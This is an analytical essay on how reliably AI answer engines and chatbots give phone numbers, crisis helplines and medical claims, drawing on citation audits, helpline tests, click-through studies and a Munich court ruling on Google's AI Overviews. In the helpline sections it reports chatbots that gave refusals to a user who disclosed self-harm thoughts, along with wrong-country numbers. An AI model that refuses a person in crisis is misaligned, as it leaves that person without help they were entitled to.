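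Seo and colleagues found that the models that stayed closest to the pages they cited often chose worse pages. Claude Haiku failed to reflect the cited page in only 12% of its citations, but 30% led to a type of source that the researchers considered unsuitable for the subject, such as a personal blog on a medical question. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources only 8% of the time but failed to reflect the cited page in 42% of its citations. Readers therefore can't assume that an answer appears on the cited page just because the website is respectable.

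A good answer also doesn't guarantee that the same search will produce a good one later. When the same search produced an overview on two different days, the text was identical in 0.06% of cases and the set of links was identical in 0.24%.

### From claims to answers

An 11% rate for claims is compatible with a much higher rate for answers, because an answer contains many claims. If each claim has a chance p of being unsupported, independently of the others, then the share of answers with at least one unsupported claim is

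1 − (1 − p)^n

where n is the number of claims in an answer. Xu and colleagues found an average of about 13 claims per overview. With p at 0.11 and n at 13, the formula gives 78%.

The measured share is lower. Of the 7,491 overviews, 58.1% had at least one unsupported claim. Part of the gap arises because unsupported claims cluster in the same overviews, which leaves more overviews with none. The overviews with a problem had about 2.5 unsupported claims each, and in 64 overviews no claim had support.

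The rest of the gap arises because overviews vary in length, from no claims to 64, while the formula uses the average of 13 for all of them. Suppose half had 4 claims and half had 22, which gives the same average. If errors were independent, 37% of the short overviews and 92% of the long ones would contain an unsupported claim, or about 65% overall instead of 78%.

In the study by Seo and colleagues, Claude Sonnet failed on 13.1% of its citations, and its answers had 12.7 citations on average. If these failures were independent, about 83% of its answers would contain at least one. The researchers found that 62.9% did.

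The 58% rate for answers matters to a reader who intends to act on a whole answer, such as a list of steps for treating a burn. It greatly overstates the risk for someone who wants a phone number, because only that one claim has to be right. The 11% rate for claims would be the better guide for that person if phone numbers were typical claims.

### Why the two audits differ

Put side by side, "11% unsupported" and "56% not fully supported" look like a flat contradiction, but one is a share of claims and the other is a share of answers. In matching units, the two audits of AI Overviews compare like this:

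| | Audit with SimpleQA questions | Audit with trending searches |
|---|---|---|
| Date | October 2025 and February 2026 | March and April 2026 |
| Text checked | The passages that the links pointed to | The main text of the linked pages |
| Judge | HallOumi++ | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning |
| Unsupported claims | 33% | 11.0% |
| Answers with an unsupported claim | 56% of correct answers | 58% of all answers checked |

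The results for whole answers are nearly the same, but this is partly coincidence, since the rates for individual claims still differ by a factor of three. If a third of claims were unsupported independently of one another, an overview with just five claims would be fully supported 14% of the time. Oumi found full support for 44% of the correct answers, so its overviews must have been short or their unsupported claims heavily clustered.

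The questions explain some of the difference between 33% and 11%. Trending searches are about topics that many websites have just covered, whereas SimpleQA questions are often about obscure facts. A model that can't find a page about such a fact is more likely to answer from memory.

The choice of text to check claims against explains some more of the difference between the studies' results. Google's links often point to a particular passage on a page, and Oumi checked claims against those passages, leaving out overviews whose passages it couldn't locate. Oumi doesn't state how many overviews remained. Under this method, a claim confirmed two paragraphs below the linked passage would count as unsupported. Xu and colleagues were more lenient and accepted a claim if any page linked in the overview supported it. Their 11% figure therefore applies to a reader who is willing to open eight links.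 The chatbot results from Amani and colleagues suggest that readers who open only the link beside a claim will more often find that it doesn't support the claim.

The judges differ too. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) audited health answers with HallOumi, the public version of Oumi's model, and checked it against human coders on 100 statements. The coders found support for 67 of the statements and HallOumi for 54. In 16 of their 19 disagreements, the coders saw support that HallOumi had missed. If HallOumi++ were equally strict, correcting for that would raise the share of claims counted as supported from 67% to about 77%, and more than a fifth would still be unsupported. It may well be less strict, because Oumi describes it as more accurate. Oumi checked 25 overviews by hand and found hardly any errors, but the sample was small and the company sells the technology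 it was checking.

Agnoli and colleagues compare their low rate of support with both earlier audits and explain the difference in much the same way, by their harder questions and stricter judge. These differences make it unwise to treat any one audit as the right one. For popular subjects, and for a reader who searches all the links, it seems fair to estimate that about one claim in ten goes beyond its sources. The rate should be higher for obscure subjects and for readers who open only one link.

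Neither figure transfers well to phone numbers. Before checking each page, Xu and colleagues removed its headers, footers and navigation menus, where many organisations put their number. An overview with the Quillmere Clinic's number, copied from the foot of its contact page, would have counted as unsupported although any visitor to the page could see it. Oumi's method could make the same mistake if the link pointed to a passage higher up. The more lenient method can also make the opposite mistake. If the number is in the main text of the contact page but the link beside it leads to the news story, that method would pass the claim as long as the overview linked to the contact page somewhere else.

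The searches are also a poor match for practical questions. Only 74 of the overviews from trending searches came under health and 23 under travel and transport, the subjects where people most need a working phone number. Even in those subjects, few trending searches would have been for a phone number.

### Counting phone numbers

The closest count of how often answers go beyond their sources comes from Seer Interactive, a marketing agency whose headline finding is that AI gets phone numbers wrong 36% of the time. Seer asked seven systems (ChatGPT, Meta's assistant, Perplexity, Claude, Gemini, and Google's AI Mode and AI Overviews) 178 questions such as "What is Chase Bank's phone number?" They gave a number 91% of the time. Otherwise, they typically cited the limits of their knowledge, said the company had no phone support, or sent the user to the company's website. Not giving a number would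 have been right for a company like Swiggy, which had no general helpline for years.

Seer then compared the numbers with three different things:

| Where Seer looked for the number | Share that matched |
|---|---|
| The page the answer linked to | 93% |
| The company's own customer service pages | 64% |
| The company's Google Business Profile | 27% |

Seer's headline error rate of 36% comes from the customer service pages, and it is too harsh because it counts every mismatch as an error. In Seer's own example, the hotel company IHG, an AI Overview gave one number, another system gave a different one taken from a complaints website, and the company's site listed several by country. Seer concedes that all of them may reach IHG. Callers mainly need the right organisation to answer, and the share of numbers that fail to do this is probably below 36%, but Seer doesn't report calling any of them.

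The match rate with business profiles was low, which Seer thinks is because profiles tend to show a corporate number instead of the customer service line. A large company has many correct numbers, so an auditor who accepts only one will mark many correct answers as errors.

The 93% is more interesting than the headline figure because it measures how often the linked page contained the number. If Seer applied both tests to the same answers, at least 29% of the numbers (93 minus 64) were on the linked page but not on the company's own customer service pages. Those would make up at least four fifths of the mismatches. So for well-known brands, a doubtful number usually has a source, and the problem is which source the answer used. Other organisations' pages made up 59% of the citations. GetHuman, a directory of customer service numbers, was one of the most common, and when an answer cited it,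 the number matched the one on GetHuman's site 83% of the time.

Seer takes the 93% as evidence that the systems didn't hallucinate these numbers, which goes a little too far, since a model can recall a number from training and then cite a page that happens to have it. But for a caller who opens the link to check, 93% is a better result than either audit found for claims in general.

Seer's accuracy scores for individual systems don't fit its overall figure. The scores range from 68% for ChatGPT to 89% for Gemini, yet the overall rate is 64%, and an average can't be lower than every rate that goes into it. The scores must therefore come from a different test, or from different answers, than the 64%. They don't fit the overall rates on the other two tests either, because 93% is above the highest score and 27% is far below the lowest. Perhaps a number counted as accurate if it matched any of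 the three sources, or perhaps Seer left out companies for which it had no customer service page. Seer doesn't explain the difference, and until it does, these scores aren't a good reason to prefer Gemini to ChatGPT.

The sample is also small. Even if the 178 questions had been selected at random, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 57% to 71%, rather than 64%. They weren't random, because Seer chose well-known brands in industries such as banking, travel and retail. Results may be worse for smaller organisations. When Seer's chief executive asked six systems for the agency's own contact details, four gave a phone number, and only one was right. That is an anecdote, but it fits the expectation that models do worst on numbers that appear on few pages.

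Seer also sells services to companies that want to influence how they appear in AI answers, and its article ends by offering them. This commercial interest helps explain why Seer based its headline on the test for which clients can most easily buy a remedy, and why it calls every mismatch wrong. The interest is no reason to think that Seer made anything up, and a company that only wanted to frighten clients would probably not have published the 93% figure.

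According to Engage Web's *Research finds AI chatbots providing incorrect info on UK retailers*, Searchable, which sells a service for tracking how brands appear in AI answers, ran more than 72,000 prompts through ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. For 64% of the businesses, a chatbot made at least one incorrect statement. The match with Seer's 64% is a coincidence, and this figure has the same problem of units as the audits of AI Overviews. It counts businesses, so if only 1% of answers were wrong, a business covered by 100 prompts would still have a 63% chance of at least one error. Searchable's finding on postcodes, which are arbitrary in much the same way as phone numbers, is more useful. About one in ten answers about a shop's location put it in the wrong postcode, even though the prompt had named the town.

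Seer's count seems to be the only one so far that covers phone numbers specifically, but an independent one wouldn't be hard to do. Researchers could list 1,000 organisations, with as many village clinics as banks and some with no phone line, and ask each engine for their numbers. They would then check the whole of each linked page, including the footer, and compare the answer with every number the organisation publishes. They would have to call any numbers that these checks didn't settle, preferably after telling their ethics committee that some calls would reach strangers.

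## Health questions: helplines, clinics and medical claims

Seer asked about banks, shops and hotels. Most people who get a wrong number for one of those can easily look for another. A person who asks a chatbot for a suicide helpline and gets a wrong number may not search again. Several groups have tested how chatbots answer such requests.

### The right number in the wrong country

Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski (2025), researchers at Wroclaw Medical University in Poland, tested 24 chatbots built for mental health and five general ones, including ChatGPT and Gemini. They sent each chatbot a series of messages modelled on the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which clinicians use to assess suicide risk. The messages went from feeling very depressed to a statement of immediate intent. According to the university's *AI in Mental Health Crisis*, the researchers checked whether each chatbot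 reacted responsibly, gave the correct emergency number, recommended a specialist and was clear about its limits.

Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026) reports that none of the 29 chatbots gave an adequate response. Fifteen responses were marginal, meaning they fell short but didn't seem to increase the risk, and 14 were inadequate. Of the 29 chatbots, 23 suggested emergency care, but 18 of those first gave a number for another country. So at most five of the 29, or 17%, gave a usable number at the first attempt. After the researchers told the chatbots where the user was, just over half gave the right number.

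Accounts of this study differ on how the chatbots failed. Pichowicz told Science in Poland's *Mental health chatbots fail to respond adequately to suicide risk* that incorrect emergency numbers were the most common error, and that many apps listed American ones if they didn't have the user's location. Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026) write in *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* that 48% of the chatbots failed entirely to direct users to emergency services. That figure is hard to reconcile with 23 of 29 suggesting emergency care, which leaves only six that didn't. Another review, *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, seems more accurate in reporting that most of the chatbots offered emergency resources but often couldn't give accurate details.

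The Verge, a technology news site, published a similar test from London in December 2025. In *Chatbots are struggling with suicide hotline numbers*, Hart describes telling several chatbots that he was having thoughts of hurting himself and asking for a crisis line number.

| Chatbot | First reply | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gemini | Correct local numbers | Nothing more was needed |
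| Claude, Character.AI, DeepSeek | US crisis lines, in some cases with a few international ones or a question about location | Local help once he said he was in the UK |
| Grok | A refusal and a pointer to an international association | Useful help once he gave his location, though it sometimes asked him to subscribe |
| Meta AI | A refusal | Florida numbers when he left out self-harm; local help after Meta fixed what it called a glitch |
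| Replika | A cheerful remark about its own name | UK numbers when he repeated the request |
| Ash | The US line | Local help in a pop-up box when he tested a later version |
| Earkick, Therachat | US numbers only | No later result reported for either app |

Two of these 11 answered correctly on the first attempt, about the same share as in Poland. One journalist ran the test with one main prompt, and answers vary between attempts, so the table is a poor basis for ranking products.

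A language model has no information about where a user is unless the user provides it or the company's software adds a location to the model's input, which helps explain the errors. When Hart used a VPN, which makes a connection appear to come from another country, ChatGPT and Gemini gave numbers for that country, evidently using a location taken from the connection. Claude and Meta AI also had his location, since they could tell him where he was when he asked, but they had still offered American lines. The chatbots without access to his location could have asked for it first, and the experts Hart interviewed would have preferred that to a question buried beneath a wrong answer.

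### True, supported and no use to the caller

An answer can pass tests of correctness, support and faithfulness and still be useless to the person asking. Suppose a chatbot tells someone in London that the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline answers calls on 988, and links to the Lifeline's website. The statement is true, the page supports it, and the model may well have taken it from there, but the service is for people in the United States.

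A user who asks for the Quillmere Clinic's number has already chosen the organisation, but one who asks for "a suicide helpline" leaves that choice to the answer engine, which can pick the wrong helpline and still give its number correctly. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, asks whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's context and intended action. Audits of links answer the first two questions but not the third, which is the only one a wrong-country helpline fails.

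This is also why the wrong numbers in these tests are mostly real, not invented. National helpline numbers appear on thousands of pages, so models have learned them well. Much of the English text about suicide prevention is American, so a model is most likely to give an American number when nothing in the conversation indicates a country. A model with a better memory would make the same mistake with more confidence. Web search doesn't necessarily fix this, because a search for "suicide hotline" that doesn't name a country can easily return an American page.

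### An old number that still works

Real numbers can also be out of date. Ryan McBain of RAND, an American research institute, and his colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each, and collected 9,000 responses. PsyPost reports that ChatGPT consistently referred people to an older hotline number instead of the current one, 988.

The model almost certainly memorised this number, because an invented one would probably have varied over so many attempts. In 2022 the United States introduced 988 for a service that had used a ten-digit number for more than 15 years. The training data for ChatGPT-4o mini, the model McBain tested, probably included far more pages with the old number than with the new one. This kind of error should become less common as newer text enters the training data, and there is some evidence that it has. Elbarbary and colleagues describe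 a study that tested seven chatbots in spring 2023 and again in summer 2024, and found more emphasis on 988 the second time.

ChatGPT's error was also much less harmful than it sounds. According to the list of helplines at the end of Hart's article, the Lifeline's original number is still available, so a caller who used it would get through, although 988 is easier to remember and also takes texts. The Quillmere Clinic's old number, 555-0187, now reaches somebody else. An audit that marks both numbers simply as "outdated" would not show that one of them still reaches the right service.

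### Newer models and American questions

Leading models now handle crises better than earlier versions in several respects. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between dozens of models and users in distress. Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* reports that the leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly. But a model might urge the user to seek support and supply harmful material in the same reply, so a hotline number is weak evidence that the rest of an answer is safe.

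Models still differ widely in how often they give harmful replies to people who may be in crisis. In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2026) had five models answer 2,046 messages that suggested a crisis. GPT-5-nano and DeepSeek-V3.2 rarely gave harmful replies, while GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Scout and Grok 4 Fast gave them much more often. All five relied on formulaic responses and often misread the user's situation. The study didn't test whether phone numbers in the replies were correct.

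*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on referrals. Clinicians wrote the user's side of 718 conversations and listed what a good reply to each should do, such as naming a particular crisis service. Three language models then judged the replies of 25 frontier models against these lists. When a model fully recognised the crisis, it still missed at least one of the listed steps for getting help 35.3% of the time. The rate was 15.9% for the strongest model and 69.6% for the weakest.

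The researchers looked more closely at 200 of the conversations in the 35.3% and found that 94.5% still offered some route to human help, and 77% named a crisis line or emergency service. The other 5.5% offered no route. If the sample is typical, that is about 2% of the conversations in which the model recognised a crisis (0.055 × 0.353). In some of the others, the model had mentioned a route earlier but left it out of its last reply, the only one scored.

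Little of the shortfall is due to inability. When the researchers showed models one of their own incomplete replies beside one that met the missed criterion, the models mostly preferred their own. Once they saw the criterion, they could nearly always identify the reply that met it. In 39% of the cases about getting help, they explicitly defended the omission. Rein and colleagues don't settle whether the models were right, because how soon to mention a helpline is partly a clinical question.

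This benchmark, however, is poorly suited to catching wrong-country numbers. Its lists assume American crisis services, as the researchers acknowledge, so a model that gave everyone 988 could score well. Several of the replies that were useless to Hart in London might have passed. Nobody seems to have repeated the Polish or London test on the leading models of late 2026. Meta and Ash both changed their products soon after Hart's first attempts, which suggests the problem isn't hard to fix once a company notices it.

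Apps built for mental health have further to go. Knysh and Pohrebniak (2026), in *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework*, had three psychologists score six of them between December 2025 and January 2026. The apps averaged 3.6 points out of 13 for their hotline features and 1.4 out of 4 for adapting to the user's country and language. Youper gave shortened web links that users could neither tap nor copy. One of its links that did work led to Wikipedia's list of crisis lines, and another set off a browser security warning. (One of the two researchers works for Elomia Health, which makes a competing product, and the scores don't cover whether the numbers were accurate.)

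Dead links like these are easy to spot, but that helps little in a crisis. Distress narrows people's attention, and Knysh and Pohrebniak warn that each extra tap raises the risk that someone abandons the task.

### Clinics, pharmacies and poison centres

No comparable test seems to exist for the numbers of clinics, pharmacies or poison centres, and the results for crisis lines are a poor guide to them. Unlike a national helpline's number, a village clinic's appears on few pages, so telling the chatbot which country the user is in would barely help.

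A pharmacy chain may have a well-known customer service line and hundreds of branch numbers, and a customer with a question about a prescription usually needs the branch. The case of the Spanish engineer who got calls meant for an online pharmacy shows that chatbots sometimes give wrong numbers for pharmacies, but one case can't show how often this happens.

Poison centres are more like crisis lines, because the right number depends on the country. The United States has one national number for the public. In the United Kingdom, the National Poisons Information Service advises health professionals, and the public should ring the NHS on 111. An answer engine that gave a worried parent the National Poisons Information Service's number would be giving an accurate number for the UK service, but one meant for health professionals.

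### Medical statements and their links

Most health answers make claims about symptoms, drugs and tests, and contain no phone number. The links beside these claims are supposed to let readers check them.

Wu and colleagues (2025) tested such links in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*. Their system, SourceCheckup, splits an answer into separate statements and uses a language model to check each one against the sources the answer cites. They asked seven models 800 medical questions and examined about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of the answers were not fully supported. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the answers were not fully supported. Doctors who assessed the material independently reached similar results.

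Those two figures for GPT-4o imply that unsupported statements cluster in the same answers, as they did in AI Overviews. If the fully supported answers were about as long as the others, roughly 60% of the statements in the others had no support. So a reader who has time to open only two links in an answer, and finds nothing relevant behind either, has good reason to distrust the rest of it.

The models in that study are now old, and SourceCheckup doesn't seem to have been repeated on the leading models of 2026. The closest study is the audit of health answers by Agnoli and colleagues, which also found a low rate of support. Newer models may well do better than GPT-4o did, but the problem is unlikely to have gone away, since recent audits on other subjects still often find it.

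*Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) compared the two features across 1,508 real searches about pregnancy and baby care. When both appeared on the same page, they were inconsistent with each other 33% of the time. Only 11% of the overviews and 7% of the snippets included a medical safeguard, such as advice to see a doctor.

Google has defended AI Overviews by comparing their accuracy to that of featured snippets. That comparison could be true without being very reassuring. If all these inconsistencies were flat contradictions, at least one of the two answers would be wrong on a third of the pages, and the two error rates would average at least 16%. This is an illustration, not an estimate, because some of the differences are surely milder. A parent who sees both answers at least has a warning to check them.

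The Guardian published an investigation of AI Overviews on health in January 2026. One overview advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat food. Specialists told the newspaper that these patients need the opposite, because many struggle to keep their weight up and must do so to tolerate treatment. Another overview gave normal ranges for liver blood tests with little of the context needed to interpret them, so someone with serious liver disease might conclude they were well.

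Google replied that many of the examples it had received were incomplete screenshots and that, from what it could assess, the overviews linked to well-known, reputable sources and recommended seeking expert advice. The objection to the screenshots is fair, since a screenshot can cut off a qualification. However, a reputable website may not support the statement that links to it. Google later removed the overviews for some searches about liver tests, but the newspaper found that slightly different wordings still produced them.

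In both examples, as with the American helpline in London, the page can be sound, and the harm comes from passing its information to somebody to whom it doesn't apply. Cutting down on fat is ordinary advice for a healthy adult, and a normal range for a liver test may be accurate for a particular laboratory and group of patients. A reader who clicks the link will find the same information there, and will catch the error only by noticing whom the page was written for. This is harder than comparing the digits of a phone number, especially for people who are ill and frightened.

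### A fallible number or none

One objection to concern about wrong helpline numbers is that a number that might be wrong is better than no number. If it works, someone gets help, and if it doesn't, they can look for another. This is a serious objection because giving no answer can also do harm. One model in the study by Rein and colleagues returned nothing in 7.5% of conversations. Ateev Mehrotra, a co-author of the RAND study, told The Standard that cautious lawyers might prefer chatbots not to answer anything with the word "suicide" in it, "and that's not what we want."

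How good the objection is depends on whether the number connects and whether the person tries again. Call the chance that the number works p, and the chance that someone looks again after a failed call r. Let s be the chance that a person who looks for a helpline alone finds one that works. Someone with a number gets through with probability p + (1 − p)rs, and someone without one with probability s. Giving the number is therefore better when

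p > s(1 − r) / (1 − rs)

If everyone tries again after a failure, the right-hand side is zero, and any chance of success justifies giving the number. If nobody does, the number has to be at least as reliable as the person's own search. For example, if 60% of people would find a helpline on their own and half would try again after a failure, the number needs to work about 43% of the time.

For an American who gets 988, p is close to one, and the objection clearly holds. In the Polish test, at most five of the 23 chatbots that suggested emergency care (22%) gave a usable number first. On the same assumption about s, more than four in five people would have to try again after a failed call for a number that unreliable to be better than none. The formula slightly undervalues the chatbots' answers, because a refusal may itself discourage someone from looking, but it also slightly overvalues them,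 because it ignores the time a failed call takes.

Nobody has measured how many people try again. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told Hart that a wrong-country number could leave someone "even more dejected and hopeless". Ashleigh Golden, a psychologist who works for a health technology company, said that people in acute distress may be unable to troubleshoot and may give up. These are expert judgments rather than data, but the tests probably overstate people's persistence, because the researchers in Wroclaw and the reporter in London were not in crisis and kept going until they got an answer.

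There is better evidence that getting through to a helpline helps. Knysh and Pohrebniak cite a study of 1,085 suicidal callers to the American lifeline, whose distress and hopelessness fell significantly between the start and the end of the call. Some callers might have felt better anyway, but the study still suggests that people who can't get through miss real help.

A chatbot that is unsure which helpline number to give can usually use the location it already has, ask for the country in one short question, or link to a directory of helplines by country. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) reproduces one chatbot's reply that gives 988 for the United States and Canada, 111 for the United Kingdom and the address of an international directory. A list like this can help when the user's location is unknown, though it gives the user more to read. Golden recommends a small number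 of local options, with clickable links and a choice of text, phone or chat.

Some people won't ring a helpline even if they have the correct number. Saltz and Leibowicz report that some fear the call will end with the police or an involuntary stay in hospital. They also cite research on adolescents with depression and anxiety, which found that connecting a patient directly to the next service works significantly better than sending an electronic referral. As of early 2026, they knew of no AI company that connected users at risk of suicide directly to a person. The chatbots gave out contact details, and users had to make the call themselves.

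## Who checks, who is harmed and who is responsible

A link can reveal a wrong phone number only to readers who follow it, so the last premise in the argument for trusting a linked answer is that readers open the page and check. Two studies have recorded how often Google users do this.

### How often readers open the links

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, from July 2025, uses the browsing records of 900 American adults who agreed to install a tracking app. They made 68,879 different Google searches in March 2025, and 12,593 of these (18%) produced an AI summary. People clicked on a link inside the summary in 1% of their visits to pages with one. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

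The 1% figure is approximate. Pew's researchers couldn't see people's screens, so they ran the same searches again in April and assumed the same pages had shown summaries in March. They also collected at most three links from each summary, so they could miss a click on a fourth. The true rate could be a few times higher, but even at 5%, people would click none of the summary's links in 19 visits out of 20.

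Searches that produce summaries differ from those that don't, so the gap between 8% and 15% doesn't show that summaries discourage clicking. Google produced a summary for 53% of searches with ten or more words but only 8% of those with one or two. Someone who types just the name of a website probably wants to visit it, and will click through regardless of what else is on the page.

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, dealt with this problem by running a randomised experiment. They recruited 1,065 Americans who used Chrome on a desktop computer and followed them for two weeks in January and February 2026. For 374 of them, a browser extension removed AI Overviews as the page loaded and moved the other results up to fill the space. Another 396 saw Google's ordinary pages. Over 95% of the people in these two groups either noticed no change or weren't sure.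 These are the results for searches that triggered an overview:

| | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to other websites, per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches without such a click | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks per search, overview at the top of the page | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Clicks per search, overview lower down | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Showing the overview reduced clicks by 38%. The two groups behaved almost identically on searches that triggered no overview, which is good evidence that the overviews caused the difference. The effect came entirely from overviews at the top of the page, where more than 80% of them appeared.

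In a later article, Agarwal and Sen reported the drop as 39.8% and found that links inside overviews received about 8% of all clicks. If that means all clicks on pages with an overview, the rate is roughly 3 clicks per 100 overviews. If it also includes clicks on pages without one, the rate is closer to 10. Either rate is higher than Pew's, but people still did not click a link in at least nine out of ten overviews.

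Conversational search may lead to even less checking. The extension sent the remaining 295 participants to Google's AI Mode, where they made 0.36 clicks per search, compared with 0.52 for people with the ordinary pages. Many of the AI Mode participants dropped out or bypassed the extension, so this comparison is much weaker than the main one.

### What a missing click means

We can't conclude that 99% of readers trust whatever the summary contains. Someone who searches for the Quillmere Clinic may already half remember the number, see the same digits in an ordinary result without opening it, or decide not to call. Pew found that people ended their browsing session after 26% of pages with a summary and 16% of pages without one, but browsing records can't show how many of them left to make a phone call.

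Some evidence also suggests that people skip links more for convenience than because they trust AI. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, overviews reduced clicks by about 0.28 per search among people who were comfortable with AI tools and 0.15 among the rest. The difference between people with high and low trust in AI-generated information was smaller and could easily be due to chance. After two weeks without overviews, people's trust in AI information and satisfaction with Google were also about the same as in the other group.

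None of this shows whether a link makes an answer more believable to people who don't open it. Agarwal and Sen removed overviews and their links together, so they couldn't separate their effects. To find out, researchers would have to show people the same answers with and without links, preferably including some links to irrelevant pages. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment with mock search pages in which AI summaries shifted people's attitudes and policy support, so people do take in what they read there, with or without the links.

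Not checking can be sensible. Suppose that opening the link takes 20 seconds, that the page always reveals a wrong number, and that one number in 100 is wrong. Readers would then spend about 33 minutes checking for every wrong call they avoided, and a wrong call usually takes only a minute or two. If one number in five is wrong, they would spend only 100 seconds per wrong call avoided, and checking may be worthwhile. Readers rarely know which of these rates applies to the number in front of them. Checking is more valuable when a wrong number might reach a fraudster, because one such call can cost hundreds of dollars.

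But this calculation counts only what the caller loses. It leaves out the person who answers.

### The caller and the owner of the number

Callers can lose privacy as well as time and money. A person who thinks they are writing to a pharmacy may give their name and describe their prescription before realizing they have the wrong number, and on WhatsApp a copy of the message stays on a stranger's phone. Still, callers can protect themselves by opening the link, asking who is speaking, or hanging up. Alex Rivlin gave his card details to a false Royal Caribbean line, but he could still cancel the card.

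The owner of the number has none of these options. Fernando, the Spanish engineer who got calls meant for a pharmacy, a bike seller and a fruit supplier, hadn't asked Gemini for anything. He could find out that his number was appearing in Gemini's answers only because some callers explained or sent a screenshot. Callers who hang up when they hear an unfamiliar voice leave no clue that an AI system was involved, so some people probably get such calls without knowing why.

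Novak observes that people now treat a phone number as one of the most intimate things a stranger can know about them. It is also hard to replace, because the owner has to tell friends, employers and banks, and recover every account that sends login codes to the old number. The phone company may then assign the old number to somebody else, who will get the calls instead.

The owner of a phone number who suspects a particular chatbot of giving it out can try to reproduce the answer, but this is unreliable. First they have to guess which businesses people are asking about. Suppose they guess correctly, and the chatbot gives out their number in one of every 1,000 answers to that question. If they ask 100 times, they have about a 90% chance of never seeing it. If 10,000 other people ask, about ten of them will get the number and may call it, even though the owner's test found no evidence against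 the chatbot.

### Asking a company to stop

Google lets people request the removal of search results that show their phone number, and OpenAI takes privacy requests through an online portal. Such requests work best when the error comes from a web page, because the company can exclude that page from retrieval. They work less well for a memorised number, which stays in the model's parameters after the page is gone. An invented number has no source page to remove. An ordinary search for Fernando's number found nothing, so he had no search result to complain about.

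Owners also can't find out whether a model contains their number. Nobody can search a model's parameters like a directory, and even a developer's search of the training data wouldn't give a definite answer. A company could truthfully tell an owner that it has no record of the number while its chatbot keeps giving it out.

The best-documented complaint about an AI answer concerns a company's reputation rather than a phone number, but it shows how slow the process can be even with a lawyer. LG München I (2026), a judgment of one of Munich's regional courts, describes what happened when AI Overviews associated a Munich publishing house and its subsidiary with scams. Their lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February 2026 and sent a copy by email. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. On 10 February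 a search still produced much the same text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

By then 22 days had passed. At some point Google's system began generating a different overview, which warned readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company of a similar kind. The court ruled on 28 May, nearly four months after the first letter. These companies knew the exact words they objected to and the search that produced them, whereas the owner of a misattributed phone number usually knows neither.

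### Data protection law

In the European Union, such an owner would most naturally turn to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It requires organisations that process personal data to keep it accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase what is wrong. People can ask an organisation what data it has about them and demand that it correct errors or, in some circumstances, erase the data. The organisation has one month to respond, or three if the request is complex. If it refuses, they can complain to a national data protection authority.

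The right to correction is a poor fit for a misattributed phone number. The number does belong to Fernando, and the only error is linking it to the pharmacy. The company could correct that by finding the pharmacy's real number, but the model might still give Fernando's number for a bike shop. He needs the system to stop giving out his number, which is closer to erasure.

A company might reply that it holds no data about Fernando because its model generates the number anew each time. This defence seems weak, because the number identifies him whenever the system produces it, and it makes no difference to him whether it came from a document. The defence is better against a request for access, since the company may have nothing to show him.

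Correction can also be technically difficult. In 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority because ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI said it couldn't correct the date and couldn't block it without also blocking other information about the person. A phone number should be easier to block than a birthday, because few legitimate answers contain that exact string of digits.

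The GDPR doesn't protect companies, as LG München I confirmed when it declined to apply the regulation in the publishers' case. An incorporated clinic that loses patients because an answer engine sends them elsewhere would have to rely on another law. The court also found that the EU's AI Act didn't help the publishers. That act at most lets people complain to a supervisory authority, and it leaves their other legal remedies unchanged.

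### Whose statement is it?

The publishers won most of their case under ordinary German law on reputation. Google had argued that it only runs a search engine, which automatically displays other people's information. German courts have held that a search engine must act against a linked page only once it learns of an obvious violation. If that rule had applied to overviews, Google would have had little liability.

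The court decided that an overview is Google's own statement. The overview in this case began with "Yes", organised the supposed evidence under headings and told readers what to do. Above all, it contained claims that weren't in any of the linked pages. The first source it cited, a law firm's warning about a different company, didn't mention the publishers. Giving the Quillmere Clinic's number beside a link to the news story about its waiting room would be a harmless version of the same mistake.

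Google also argued that sensible users understand that an overview rests on other people's pages, know not to trust AI blindly, and can follow the links to check. The court accepted that users may be able to check, but held that this doesn't excuse a false statement. It compared overviews to newspaper headlines. A publisher can be liable for a headline that is false on its own, even if the article corrects it, because many people read only the headline. The court added that overviews would be much less useful if everybody had to treat them as unreliable and open every link.

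The figures from Pew and from Agarwal and Sen support the court's view of how people read, though the court didn't refer to browsing data. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that Google responded to the judgment by repeating that people can "dig deeper and verify". People rarely do, and Google has much more reason than most to know this.

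The court also rejected Google's remaining defences. Google had cited negative reviews of the publisher as a basis for the overviews' claims, and had argued that there was nothing left to prohibit because the text had since changed. *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), an analysis by the German law firm SKW Schwarz, explains that the risk of repetition remained because nobody can see inside the model well enough to rule out similar text in future. Among other statements, the court prohibited the claim that the publisher couldn't be reached by telephone. It can fine Google up to €250,000 for each violation.

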